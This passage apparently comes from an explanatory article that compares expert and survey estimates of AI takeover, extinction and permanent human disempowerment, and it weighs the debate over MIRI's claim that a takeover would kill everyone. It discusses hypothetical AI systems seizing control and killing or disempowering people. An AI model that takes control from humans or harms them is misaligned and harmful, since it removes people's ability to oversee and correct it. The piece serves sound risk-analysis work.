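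Hubinger's figure combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that nobody survives it. If one takeover in four ended in extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, the chance of takeover within ten years would have to be more than 40% to produce Hubinger's 10%. If nearly every takeover ended in extinction, a chance of slightly more than 10% would be enough. Greenblatt also allows 300 years for extinction to happen, while Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten.

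Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that a takeover leads to extinction gives a 9% chance of both, close to Hubinger's figure. Someone could therefore agree with Hubinger's figure and still expect most takeovers to leave survivors.

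Other well-known estimates cover different outcomes. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for things going "really, really badly". Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the same week as Hubinger's statement, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and that "most people could die". He gave no probability for those deaths.

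*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published values of *p(doom)*, the informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, including 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 46% for Christiano and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. It warns that many of the experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. Christiano, for example, thinks there is a good chance of a bad future in which people survive, and his 46% includes that outcome.

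Forecasters outside the field tend to give lower estimates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't show how many of them expect people to die. In 2023, respondents were asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A researcher who expects AI to rule over billions of living people can give the same answer as one who expects it to kill everyone.

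AI Impacts ran the survey using four similar wordings, according to its *FAQ*. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%, so the result is fairly robust to small changes in wording, but it doesn't separate death from loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that such questions inflate the danger.

Estimates also depend on who is asked, because people who attend events on the subject or make a career of it are more worried than most. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

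*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, asked separately about mass loss of life and disempowerment without it. The median chance of each, given the creation of AGI, was 15%. But only 12 people answered the first question, and some later ones got between five and seven answers, so the medians mean little. The more useful result is that about 80% of 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, so that person's p(doom) is 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

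### What the numbers are worth

There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a death toll. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects comparable kinds of event as starting points, but notes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The choice of comparison can determine the estimate. Greenblatt keeps his estimate of deaths during the takeover fairly low, partly because human coups usually kill a small share of a country's people. Several commenters replied that coup leaders need people to rule over, but AIs might not.

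Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. In one forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That may explain some low estimates, but not the gap between Greenblatt and Soares, who know the arguments equally well.

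In a comment on MIRI's communications strategy (2024), Matthew Barnett objected that MIRI's forecasts of doom make no new predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Others answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as a weak chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program, but can be sure that it will win. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes a contest between two united sides, which is part of what MIRI needs to prove. Another commenter pointed out that people who predict the climate of 2100 also predict the climate of 2040.

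This is a good objection to confidence, but it also applies to low estimates, including Barnett's own figure of a chance of doom below 20%, which is no easier to test. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and thinks an average toll of 90% instead of 25% would change few decisions, since either would be a disaster. One reader suggested that people may not know enough to give a number at all.

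Greenblatt's percentages are still useful for finding where people disagree. Researchers could also improve some of the inputs by testing whether AI systems give anything up for people when nobody rewards them for it, and whether rival systems keep agreements. But they can't yet test whether this behavior would last in a far more capable AI, so the most important input will probably remain a guess.

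### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

MIRI (2024) expects humans to go extinct if they lose control to AI systems smarter than people, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the claim in the title of their book. Greenblatt accepts that someone who thinks extinction is more than 75% likely after a takeover can honestly say that a takeover will kill everyone. But he doubts that Soares and Yudkowsky are committed to that view. Soares had written that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a converted asteroid, in an alien zoo or perhaps around a star of its own. Greenblatt complains that MIRI built its message around a memorable phrase without answering the strongest arguments against it.

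A MIRI staff member replied that they would not feel comfortable using such confident language if they thought outcomes like these had even a 10% chance, and that they considered them far less likely than that. If MIRI came to expect that some people would survive, the staff member would want it to change its message, even if the new one were less forceful.

Another participant worried that exaggerating the deaths could frighten people into supporting Soares's priorities. Soares cares more about who controls the distant galaxies than about whether a few people survive, but most people care more about whether they and their families will die. The participant compared such exaggeration to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

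Soares denied that his essay was misleading, saying it covered only an indifferent AI. His comparison with seatbelt advice is a reasonable defence of leaving out alien buyers and simulations. It is a weaker defence of leaving out an AI that lets people live on Earth or in a shelter, because those people wouldn't have died in any sense.

Anyone who thinks an AI would almost certainly have no motive to spare people can honestly say that everyone would die. But the claim depends on that one estimate, and informed people put the chance of such a motive anywhere from about 1% to 85%. Greenblatt and Soares agree on much of the rest, including that survivors would lose control of the future. Even on Greenblatt's figures, a takeover would kill about four billion people on average.
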